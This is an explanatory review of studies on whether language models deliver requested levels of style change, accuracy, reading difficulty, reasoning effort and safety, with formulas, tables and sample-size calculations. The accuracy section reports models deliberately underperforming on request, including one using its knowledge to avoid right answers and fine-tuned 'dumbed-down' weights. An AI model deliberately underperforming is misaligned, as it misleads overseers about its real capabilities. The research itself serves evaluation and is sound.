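| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (0.35, 0.35) | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| (0.3, 0.3), an unchanged copy | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

If a sweep measured only difficulty, the first output would count as a complete success. Orthogonality measures the direction of a change, not its size, so the second and third outputs have the same orthogonality even though the third has barely changed. For a copy, the formula divides zero by zero, but Chang and colleagues treat copying as a trivial way to minimize orthogonality.

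### What the models changed

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount: median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Some miscalibration is unavoidable, since a model can't know exactly how much "slightly" means. Orthogonality hardly improved with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median, and its score of 0.718 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested and the actual change. The prompts in these runs explicitly told the models not to change anything else.

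Orthogonality also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions, so 0.718 is not the share of the change that affected unrequested properties. Most goals involved three changes. If a user wants equal changes in difficulty, formality and length and the model changes only length, the orthogonality is √(2/3) = 0.82, even though no unrequested property has changed.

Testing two properties at a time gives better evidence of side effects. When Llama-3.3-70B was told to change reading difficulty, its harder texts were also more formal, even though the instructions did not mention formality. The model's median error was 0.404 when it was asked to move both properties in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions, for example towards harder but less formal text. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the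 same pattern.

### Prompting, sampling and training

Better prompts mostly brought the amount of change closer to the amount requested. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific editing instructions and removing the instruction to leave everything else unchanged lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

Best-of-N sampling had a larger effect. When the researchers generated four rewrites and kept the one with the lowest steering error, the 8B model's median error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's, and its median orthogonality fell to 0.673. So the model can write texts with smaller side effects, but it seldom does. Each further doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031. These results are a best case because the researchers selected rewrites using the same formulas as the test.

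For reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues used a simpler task with only difficulty and formality, one of which the prompt asked to change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with the steering error as a penalty and tested it on 1,024 requests with new source texts. These results are averages, not medians:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
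| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error cut miscalibration by 70% but left orthogonality slightly higher. The paper's text reports a fall to 0.121, but its table lists that value under best-of-128 sampling. The comparison slightly favors the original model, because it returned the source unchanged in 13.2% of cases and the trained model never did. If those copies count as zero, the original model averaged 0.147/0.868 = 0.169 on the texts it changed, so training may have slightly reduced side effects. The last two rows show that a model that learns only to avoid side effects misses the requested change by more than if it had done nothing, so one measure is not enough.

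Chang and colleagues also asked the trained model to change both properties. The gap in orthogonality between opposite-direction and same-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, which they take as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because orthogonality got worse on the easier same-direction requests, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests it improved only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

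The formulas also have limits. In one example, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding phrases like "totally getting roasted". The filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. By the formula, this is a large side effect, but a reader may not find the new version any harder. When Llama-3.1-8B judged which of two versions was harder, longer, more formal or more diverse, it agreed with the formulas 67% to 84% of the time.

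The tested models range from a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to models from spring 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so the figures do not describe current systems. The peer-reviewed version (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same main results, and no one seems to have replicated them on newer models yet.

Labroo and colleagues ran the closest later study, which tested whether models could still put five levels of one property in order when the prompt also requested a level of a second. For humor in texts written from structured data, Llama-3.2-11B's rank correlation was 0.73 with humor alone, 0.31 with persuasiveness held at a fixed level and 0.17 with persuasiveness varying at random. Qwen3-14B was much steadier on stories, at 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. A second request can therefore weaken control of the first, but these figures don't show whether raising humor has the side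 effect of changing persuasiveness when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### When is a side effect a fault?

Changing one property can force another to change. A more detailed answer usually needs more words, so it makes little sense to require constant length when varying the level of detail. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separate the amount of information in an answer from qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. In their tests on GPT-4, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when they pasted the same answer three times, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Because length can grow without adding detail, a tester could count distinct facts as well as words. If both double, the added detail explains the extra length, but if the words double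 and the facts rise by only 10%, most of the extra length is padding.

A writer can change formality and reading difficulty independently. In another example from Chang and colleagues, the models were asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The original model raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which adds about seven grade levels. The trained model raised it only to 1.4 syllables and cut the average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words. By the formula, that changes the grade by 11.8 × 0.3 − 0.39 × 10 = −0.4, so the text became slightly easier as well as more formal.

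A side effect is a fault if a text without it could have met the request and the user would have preferred that text. Best-of-N sampling can help with the first condition, since one sample that meets the request without the side effect shows that such a text is possible. If no sample does, that may be a limit of the model rather than the language, so we should check whether a human writer can do it. The second condition depends on the user. Someone who asks for a harder text may be happy for it to sound more formal too, unless they also asked for it to sound less formal.

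### Does the property still respond at a fixed length?

Length needs special care because it affects scores for other properties. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to be verbose. In a sweep of target quality, scores could rise similarly just because the answers got longer.

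Their correction is a regression that predicts each verdict:

log-odds of winning = model term + c · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term.

The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length have little extra effect. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate, which then varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. A tester could do the same for a sweep by replacing the model term with a term for each target.

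The adjustment is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Part of that difference may be legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

A regression also needs answers of similar length at the targets it compares. If all answers at target 0 have fewer than 100 words and all those at target 4 have more than 300, it can only extrapolate how answers of equal length would have scored. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether lengths overlap, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when they don't.

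A more serious danger is that the target affects the length of the answer. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort experimental results by controlling for variables that the treatment may have affected. Suppose that on half of its attempts at any prompt, a model has a good idea and writes a long answer of quality 8. On the other half, it has no good idea and writes an answer of quality 4, which is short when the target is low and long when the target is high.

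| | Low target | High target |
|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 8, long | 8, long |
| No good idea | 4, short | 4, long |
| Average of all answers | 6 | 6 |
| Average of long answers | 8 | 6 |

The target has no effect on quality, but among answers of the same length, a higher target seems to lower quality by two points. At the low target, only attempts with a good idea are long, so comparing long answers sets these attempts against a mix of attempts with and without a good idea at the higher target. Running every prompt at every target does not fix this, because whether an attempt finds a good idea is partly luck, which varies between attempts at the same prompt.

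Controlling the requested length is safer than sorting answers by their actual length. The tester adds a length request to every prompt and keeps every answer. Suppose a request for 200 words gives an average of 180 at target 0 and 260 at target 4. The tester can use separate calibration prompts to find requests that bring both averages to 200, perhaps 220 words at target 0 and 155 at target 4. If quality then rises from 1.2 to 3.1, compared with 1.0 to 3.6 when length was not controlled, the model can deliver about three quarters of the original rise without writing longer answers on average.

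This result applies only to answers of about 200 words. At that length, the curve for a detail target may flatten because the answer has no room for more detail. The tester should therefore repeat the sweep at two or three lengths and report those curves beside the one for answers of unrestricted length.

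## Can a model deliver a requested level of correctness, difficulty or effort?

Anyone who requests 200 words can check the answer by counting. Similarly, an answer key can measure correctness, a readability formula can measure difficulty, and a count of the tokens a model writes before it answers can measure reasoning effort. None of these checks requires a judge, although a readability formula only roughly approximates a reader's judgment.

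### What "60% correct" asks for

An answer key marks each answer right or wrong, so a single answer cannot be 60% correct. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a right answer misses a target of 0.6 by 0.4, and a wrong one misses it by 0.6. Even a model that gets exactly 60% of its answers right has an average single-answer error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. An accuracy target therefore applies to a set of questions, and it does not specify which ones the model should get wrong.

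Suppose a model can answer all 100 questions in a test. It could meet a request for 60% by answering each question correctly with a probability of 0.6, or by always getting the easiest 60 right and the hardest 40 wrong:

| Share correct | Random errors | Hardest 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 60% | 60% |
| Easiest 50 | 60% | 100% |
| Hardest 50 | 60% | 20% |
| Right in at least three of five attempts | 68% | 60% |

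On an easier test, the first model would still score 60%, but the second would score up to 100%. Repeating the questions would also partly undo the first model's errors.

A model that is really weaker usually falls between these cases. Item response theory, a statistical model of test results, describes its chance of answering a question correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the difference. With a = 1, the chance is 73% on a question one unit below the model's ability, 50% on one that matches it, and 27% on one a unit above. The larger a is, the closer the results come to the second column.

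### Requested and achieved accuracy

*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* tested accuracy requests on four-option multiple-choice questions. It prompted the model to answer about P% of the questions correctly and to decide question by question which ones to get right. The last column shows results for a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.5-4B, which used a separate control instead of the prompt.

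| Request | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% | about 35.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested | not reported | 23.7% |

Prompting hardly changed the open model's accuracy. Claude's and Gemini's accuracy fell, but almost all of the drop came between the requests for 60% and 40%. A model would behave this way if, on every question, it gave whichever was more likely under the request, a right or a wrong answer. It would then answer every question correctly at 60% and wrongly at 40%, because each question comes with the same instruction and the model doesn't know how it did on the others. The study doesn't test this explanation. In a related experiment, *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked Gemini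 2.5 Pro and seven other models to answer "1" with a stated probability, and found that they struggled to match it.

Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person sometimes lowered its accuracy even when giving it a target number did not. GPT-5.6's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0% when it was told to answer as a beginner student, but was 97.6% when it was told to imitate a much weaker language model. Neither instruction lets a user choose a specific level of accuracy.

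The researchers asked the model to get P% of the questions right but scored the result against P% of its normal accuracy. For Claude, a request for 80% became a target of 77.4%. This hardly changes Claude's average miss, which is 23.8 points as reported and 23.4 points against the literal request. It would matter more for a weaker model. If a model that normally scores 50% is asked for 40% and scores exactly that, its target is 20%, so it is given a miss of 20 points.

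For the fine-tuned version, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights on the answers of a weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B. They then multiplied those weights by a number α. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and larger values push it further towards the trained behaviour. Like the multiplier in activation steering, α is not itself a declared target, so the researchers calibrated it by measuring accuracy on half of the questions:

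| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 67.6% | 49.8% |

A request for 60% of normal accuracy sets a target of 53.3%, which the curve reaches at α = 1.90. That setting gave 55.9% accuracy on the other half of the questions.

### Two errors that measure different things

The study's average misses of 42 to 47 points for prompting the open model and 1.9 points for the fine-tuned control come from two different measures:

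target miss = average of |accuracy when the prompt requests τ − τ · normal accuracy|

calibration error = average of |accuracy at the setting chosen for τ − τ · normal accuracy|.

The target miss measures whether the model delivers the level requested in the prompt. The calibration error measures whether a table for converting between requested and delivered levels, built from one half of the questions, also works on the other half. A control can do badly on target miss and well on calibration error, because recalibration can correct the mismatch when the delivered level rises steadily with the requested one.

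A conversion table wouldn't help the open model, since prompting kept its accuracy between 88.5% and 90%. The case is less clear for Claude and Gemini. Some request between 40% and 60% might give them 60% accuracy, but the study doesn't search for it. Calibration would be delicate, because accuracy in that interval changes by nearly four points for each one-point change in the request. Still, comparing Claude's 23.8 with the control's 1.9 means comparing an unadjusted control with an adjusted one.

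The averages also cover different requests. The 1.9-point average covers only the 80% and 60% targets. The researchers excluded the 20% target, which the control missed by about 6 points, as out of range. The prompting average includes targets regardless of how far off the results were. The open model's three listed results miss by about 36 points on average, so the reported average of 47.1 presumably includes lower requests that the table omits.

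With 245 questions in the test half, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. Even a perfectly calibrated control would miss its target by about 2.4 points on average because of the choice of questions. The observed miss of 1.9 points is as good as this test could show, but it comes from two targets and one training run.

Tool use was harder to calibrate. In these tasks, the model has to write a structured command with the right function and arguments. The calibration error was 7.0 points for the model with 4 billion parameters and 8.0 for one with 9 billion. (The two accuracies listed for the smaller model miss their targets by only 3 and 4 points, so the 7.0 may again include other targets.)

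A conversion table is also specific to the questions used to calibrate it. When the researchers applied the setting for 60% accuracy to two public benchmarks without recalibrating, accuracy was 17.4 and 11.1 points above the target.

### Do the errors resemble real weakness?

To see which questions the fine-tuned model got wrong, the researchers chose a setting at which its accuracy was close to that of Qwen3-1.7B and sorted the questions by difficulty:

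| | All questions | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned, α = 1.25 | 75.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

The control lowered the score on every third of the questions by 15 to 21 points, close to what random errors would produce. The genuinely weaker model lost 47 points on the hard third and at most 15 on each of the other two. Each third contains only a few dozen questions, and the researchers left out questions whose difficulty they could not estimate, but the gap on hard questions is too large to be mainly noise.

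A preference for one answer letter also caused some of the errors. At the matched setting, the fine-tuned model chose option D 46% of the time, while the weaker model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. At α = 2.0, the share of D rose to 74%. The researchers measured how much the control raised D's score on average relative to the other letters, then subtracted that shift on separate questions. This raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%, recovering more than half of what the control had removed. Much of the drop therefore came from the preference for D, and the model could still work out many of the answers. Two Llama models trained the same way favored A instead.

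The errors looked more natural on tool use, where there is no answer letter to favour. Of the faulty tool-call arguments, 95% of the fine-tuned model's and 89% of the weaker model's had a wrong value. This result comes from one model family, and an attempt to repeat it on Llama was inconclusive because the weaker Llama model could barely use tools.

Prompted models can behave even less like models that are actually weak. Guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%, so Claude's score of 1.2% means it used its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

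### Reading level

A single text can meet a difficulty target, because a formula scores each text. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, defined five levels as bands of US school grades: 6–8, 8–10, 10–12, 12–14 and 14–20. A passage hit its target if its mean score on four readability formulas fell within the band. When the prompt stated the level and the passages were not later edited for difficulty, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the target in 31.6% of 38 passages, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 21.1%.

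A model that ignored the requested level and always wrote at grade 9 would hit one band in five, or about 20%. Grok's rate is therefore no evidence that the request had any effect, and 31.6% is only weak evidence. But a model with a low hit rate could still put the levels in perfect order, for example if every passage came out three grades too hard. The average grade at each requested level would show whether the passages got harder as the requested level rose.

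The researchers then put the model in a loop with a program that measured each passage and had the model replace words or restructure sentences. The program kept an edit only if it moved the passage into the band or closer to its middle, and preserved enough of the names, numbers and keywords. Within five rounds, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages hit the band. The loop needed no training, but the program stops at the same score that counts as success, so Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues claim control of the formula, not of how difficult the text is for human readers. The content check can also miss an edit that changes a sentence's meaning but keeps its names and numbers.

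The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) ranks language learners on six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe, 2026) tested GPT-4o on writing Arabic essays at these levels under five prompting conditions. The study compared more than 40 features of the essays, such as sentence length and parts of speech, with the averages of reference essays at each level. A separate model predicted reading difficulty on a 19-level scale. Both results are cosine similarities, where 1 means the values deviate from their averages in the same pattern and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

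| Prompt | Language features | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No level | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Level only | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Level and sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Level and vocabulary | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Level, vocabulary and structure | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The abstract attributes the best scores to vocabulary constraints, but in the tables and discussion they come from sentence structure. Adding required words made the match worse, perhaps because the model built sentences around them. The structural prompt also had an advantage because its instructions came from the reference essays used in the evaluation. More than 90% of those essays were synthetic.

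A cosine of 0.99 doesn't mean the essays reached the requested levels. The reference essays have an average predicted difficulty of 7.6 at A1 and 12.9 at C2, with a mean of 10.9 across the levels. If every generated level deviated from that mean by half as much as the reference level does, the cosine would be exactly 1, but essays requested at A1 would average 9.3, the reference value for A2.

The measure can also make a small error look large. At B1, the structural prompt scored −0.23 on language features because the essays were closer to B2. B1 lies near the middle of the range, so a slight change can reverse the sign of a deviation from the average. For example, the reference essays have 180 words at B1 and the average over all levels is 193, so a 200-word essay is close to the B1 figure but on the other side of the average.

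The topics also differed between levels, from a favourite day for beginners to the importance of digital education for advanced learners. This confounds topic with target, although the low score when no level was stated suggests that topics alone can't explain the match.

### Drift over a conversation

A tutor has to keep to a level for longer than one text. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model played both tutor and student, with separate chat histories. The tutor's system prompt named A1, B1 or C1 and described what a learner can do at that level. The researchers generated 30 conversations per model and level, 360 in total, with nine turns each. On the Fernández Huerta readability scale, where lower scores mean harder text, the tutor's messages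 averaged:

| Model | A1 | B1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.3 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 |

All four models kept the levels in order, but the range was narrow. According to one guide to the scale, scores around 80 suit native readers aged about 10 to 12, so even the advanced tutors wrote fairly easy Spanish. The formula was not designed for short chat messages or foreign learners, so the comparison is rough.

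Over the nine turns, the messages generally became harder at every level and the gaps between levels shrank. A beginner would face harder Spanish as the conversation continued, and a sweep that scored only the first reply would overstate the target's effect. The student model had no instructions about its level, so its replies may have contributed to these changes. Running the tutor with fixed student messages would separate the student's influence from the tutor's own drift.

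The study's significance tests don't cover the drift. They compare average scores at the three levels across whole conversations, while the evidence for shrinking gaps comes from plots by turn. A direct test would fit

outcome = a + b · level + c · turn + d · level · turn.

Here b is the level's effect at turn zero, and d is the change in that effect per turn. If b and d have opposite signs, the gaps are closing.

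### Effort: tokens spent and accuracy gained

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. More steps often improve accuracy but take longer and cost more money. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to accept an effort level r between 0.2 and 1. The prompt states this level in a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort."

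During training, the model made 16 attempts at each maths problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and

length < r · 2.5 · average length of the correct attempts,

and otherwise 0. If the correct attempts averaged 2,000 tokens, the limit would be 1,000 tokens at r = 0.2 and 5,000 at r = 1. The average comes from attempts at the same r, so when the model learns to write less, the limit falls too. An effort of 20% therefore doesn't correspond to a fifth of any fixed length. The rule also sets only an upper limit, with no penalty for an answer far below it.

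Early in training, the effort level r made little difference. By the end, both tokens and accuracy rose overall with r on three maths tests. The researchers built conversion tables from 45 problems. For tokens, they measured the length at each r as a share of the length at full effort, and the average error on new problems was 11%. The printed formula for this error averages signed differences, so overshoots and undershoots could cancel if the researchers followed it exactly. For accuracy, the average absolute error was 4%, also relative to full effort. If the model solves half of a test at full effort, a request for 80% of full accuracy means solving 40% of the test.

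Effort and correctness are separate targets, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. On one easy problem, the model wrote 224 tokens at 50% effort and 1,183 at 100%, and both answers were correct. The shorter response was only 19% of the length of the longer one, so a single response can be far from the requested share. On a competition problem, the model wrote 3,503 tokens at 50% effort and got the answer wrong.

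Kleinman and colleagues also report that the trained models match the original models' accuracy on maths with about a quarter to half of the tokens. A model without an adjustable effort level could also achieve this gain in efficiency. Outside maths, tokens and accuracy still rose overall with r, but the trained model was less accurate than the original on GPQA Diamond and MMLU, which test science and general knowledge.

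Several variations of the training show what the control depends on:

- **Wording.** Replacing the effort sentence with a statement that a correct answer earns 1 to 5 points also worked, so the control doesn't depend on one phrase.
- **A small length penalty.** Here the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus λ · tokens / points. With λ = 0.0001, the answers became shorter, but changing the points had no effect on length.
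- **A large length penalty.** With λ = 0.001, the points did affect length, but within a narrow range. A correct answer worth 1 point earned less than nothing above 1,000 tokens, and average lengths stayed below 2,000 tokens on every test.
- **An absolute limit.** Stating a maximum number of tokens in the prompt and rewarding only correct answers below it gave a smaller range of control at the same stage of training.

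The relative limit probably works better because it constrains the model to a similar degree on easy and hard problems. An absolute limit of 4,000 tokens hardly constrains the model on an easy problem and may make a hard one impossible to solve.

### Which targets work, and what they need

| Target and control | Training | Order | Closeness to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, number in the prompt | None for this purpose | Nearly flat, or one large drop | Average misses of 23.8 to 47.1 points |
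| Accuracy, adjustable weights | Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, then calibration | Falls within the calibrated range | 1.9 points on reasoning, 7.0 and 8.0 on tool use |
| Reading level in the prompt | None for this purpose | Kept on average in Spanish, with shrinking gaps | 21% to 32% in the band, in English |
| Reading level, measured and edited | None | Not reported | 92.5% to 98.8% in the band |
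| Effort in the prompt | Reinforcement learning, then calibration | Rises overall | 11% for tokens, 4% for accuracy |

The methods that came close to their targets all measured the model's own outputs, either to calibrate the control or to correct each text. With prompts alone, the outputs at best followed the order of the requested levels, as they did for the Spanish tutors. The errors in the last column use different units and cover different ranges, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

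Rewarding a model for meeting its target isn't always enough. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* first tried reinforcement learning with a reward for landing near the requested accuracy, but three versions moved accuracy by less than two points. According to the paper, the model would have had to give wrong answers to questions it could solve, and it did not discover such errors during training. Effort is probably easier to train because attempts at the same problem differ in length, so there are shorter correct ones to reward. The length of each attempt also shows whether it stayed within the limit, whereas a single right answer doesn't show whether the model is meeting a target of 60% or 90%.

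## What changes when the target is a level of safety?

A rate of harmful answers, like a rate of correct ones, can only be measured over many outputs. In most tests, harmful outputs are much rarer than wrong answers, and a model can avoid them by refusing to answer. Many safety controls also have only two settings, which limits what a sweep can show.

### Good tokens and bad tokens

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied such a control during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. A program split each document into sentences (or lines, for code) and scored every segment. It put a "good" token before each segment that reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest.

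Each of the three tasks had its own scorer. Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments, scored toxicity. A second program detected personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and a third counted violations of the official style guide in Python code. In the last two tasks, a single detection was enough for a segment to count as bad.

The researchers generated text by starting with the good token and setting the probability of the bad token to zero. Otherwise the model could have generated the bad token after a sentence or two, which would have changed its target.

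In 4,096 samples generated without a prompt, the average toxicity probability was 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the model trained with tokens. Detoxify produced both the labels and these scores, so the true drop may be smaller. For personal information, the model trained with tokens throughout had 0.0013 detections per character, compared with 0.0018 when tokens were used only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when they were used only in the last tenth. The models trained with tokens roughly matched ordinary ones on tests of language understanding but did worse on programming problems.

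These results compare separately trained models. A target swap would start the same model with the bad token instead of the good one, under the same rule against writing further tokens. Two tokens are enough for a swap but too few to show the shape of a curve, and even the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

The published toxicity threshold is 0.00056, so a sentence with a toxicity of 0.001 and one with 0.99 both count as bad. The bad token is therefore a request for a mix of toxicity levels. Suppose 95% of the bad sentences have a toxicity of 0.005 and the other 5% have 0.9. A model that has learned the token perfectly will average about 0.05, although almost none of its sentences will be near that value. If the developer raised the threshold to 0.5, the average at the bad token would jump to 0.9, even though the model would be no better at following its target.

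A graded version would keep the scores instead of reducing them to two classes. The developer could sort sentences into bins such as below 0.001, 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1 and above 0.1, with a token for each bin. Every bin, including the most toxic, needs plenty of examples. Because the bin boundaries increase by factors of ten, it makes sense to check proportionality on a logarithmic scale. A deeper problem is that the scores measure the classifier's confidence, so a score of 0.5 may belong to a sentence that is hard to classify, not to one that is moderately offensive. A graded safety target therefore needs a severity scale with a written description of each level.

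### Tags, web addresses and features

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using the higher of the scores from a language model and a smaller classifier. They rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 in an educational style, and turned those that scored 4 or 5 into refusals and moral lessons. But the control had only one level, because they inserted the same harmfulness tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages, whatever the degree of harm.

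Users of the model never write the tag. Instead, a search procedure extends several candidate texts at once and, at each step, drops the half after which the model thinks the tag most likely to come next. This puts to work the classifier that any conditioned model contains. It leaves nothing to sweep, because there is no level to request. (A tester could vary the share of candidates that the search drops, but that share is a multiplier and not a declared target.)

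Maini and colleagues' main safety measure was the share of harmful requests the model complied with. They measured this after further training on school maths problems, which tends to weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are harmless.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten texts added | 33.6% |
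| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tag added | about 8% |

When the tag appeared only in later fine-tuning, the share was about 30%. As the second row shows, removing everything unsafe from the data made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having learned how to respond to such material. If they are right, developers have a reason to keep some unsafe text and label it, which will give the model an unsafe setting.

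In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that which model was safest depended on how text was generated. They introduced the same measures at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never, and used only safe text until then. Under ordinary sampling, the base models that began the measures after 20% or 60% were the safest, but with the tag-based search, starting them at the beginning worked best. A sweep should therefore generate text the way the model's users will.

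Labels can affect safety even when nobody scored the text for safety. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, each training document came with its web address, except in the last tenth of training, which taught the model to work without one. When the model was prompted with Wikipedia's address, its average toxicity across 4,096 samples was several times lower than that of an ordinary model given no address. Detoxify again measured the toxicity, but this time it wasn't used to make the labels. However, the address also lowered the toxicity of a model trained without addresses, so some of the effect comes from what any model learns about Wikipedia.

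Web addresses have no natural order, so a tester would have to rank them to test monotonicity. The tester could measure the average toxicity of the training documents from each of ten sites, generate text conditioned on each site's address, and plot the toxicity of that text against the site's average. This would give a target-versus-realized curve, with the site's average as the target.

Castillo and colleagues' model has a much larger vocabulary of 844 features, most of them topics. For each stretch of text, a signal marks some features as active and some as inactive, and leaves out the rest. For a safety property such as violence, marking the feature inactive means the text should not contain it, while leaving it out means the model should go by the context. A tester can check that violence is most common when marked active, less common when left out, and rarest when marked inactive, but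 there is no reason to expect the middle case to be halfway between the other two.

Castillo and colleagues also swept a steering strength over 12 values on 100 topics. A language model scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each reply expressed the topic. "Quality" here combines its scores for fluency and for following the instruction:

| Strength | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic score | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
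| Quality | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

The steering works and lowers quality only modestly, but about 70% of the rise comes in the last two steps. A sweep that stopped at 2 would have shown no effect. The strongest setting steered slightly more than a plain instruction did on Qwen2.5-3B (1.31 against 1.19), a model with far more training, though Qwen's replies were more fluent (1.57 against 0.97). When the input was designed to undo the steering, the model also kept more of it than the most effective baseline methods did.

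Three people rated 150 replies, and their average topic ratings were 0.28, 1.33 and 1.62 for replies the judge had scored 0, 1 and 2. The step from 1 to 2 on the judge's scale therefore reflects a much smaller difference in human ratings than the step from 0 to 1. The study's sweep also concerns topics, so it is evidence about what a control learned in pretraining can do, not about the control of harm.

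### How many outputs does a rare harm need?

In the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, an average toxicity score of 0.0141 over 4,096 samples is equivalent to about 58 certainly toxic samples, and 0.0011 to about five. That is enough data to establish such a large drop but would not be enough to tell several low levels apart.

Seeing no harm at all is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent outputs without a single harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

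(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean outputs, the rate could still be 1%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000.

A sweep has to compare rates. To detect a difference between p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, each target needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent outputs. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

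| Harm rates | Outputs per target |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% and 1.25% | about 28,000 |

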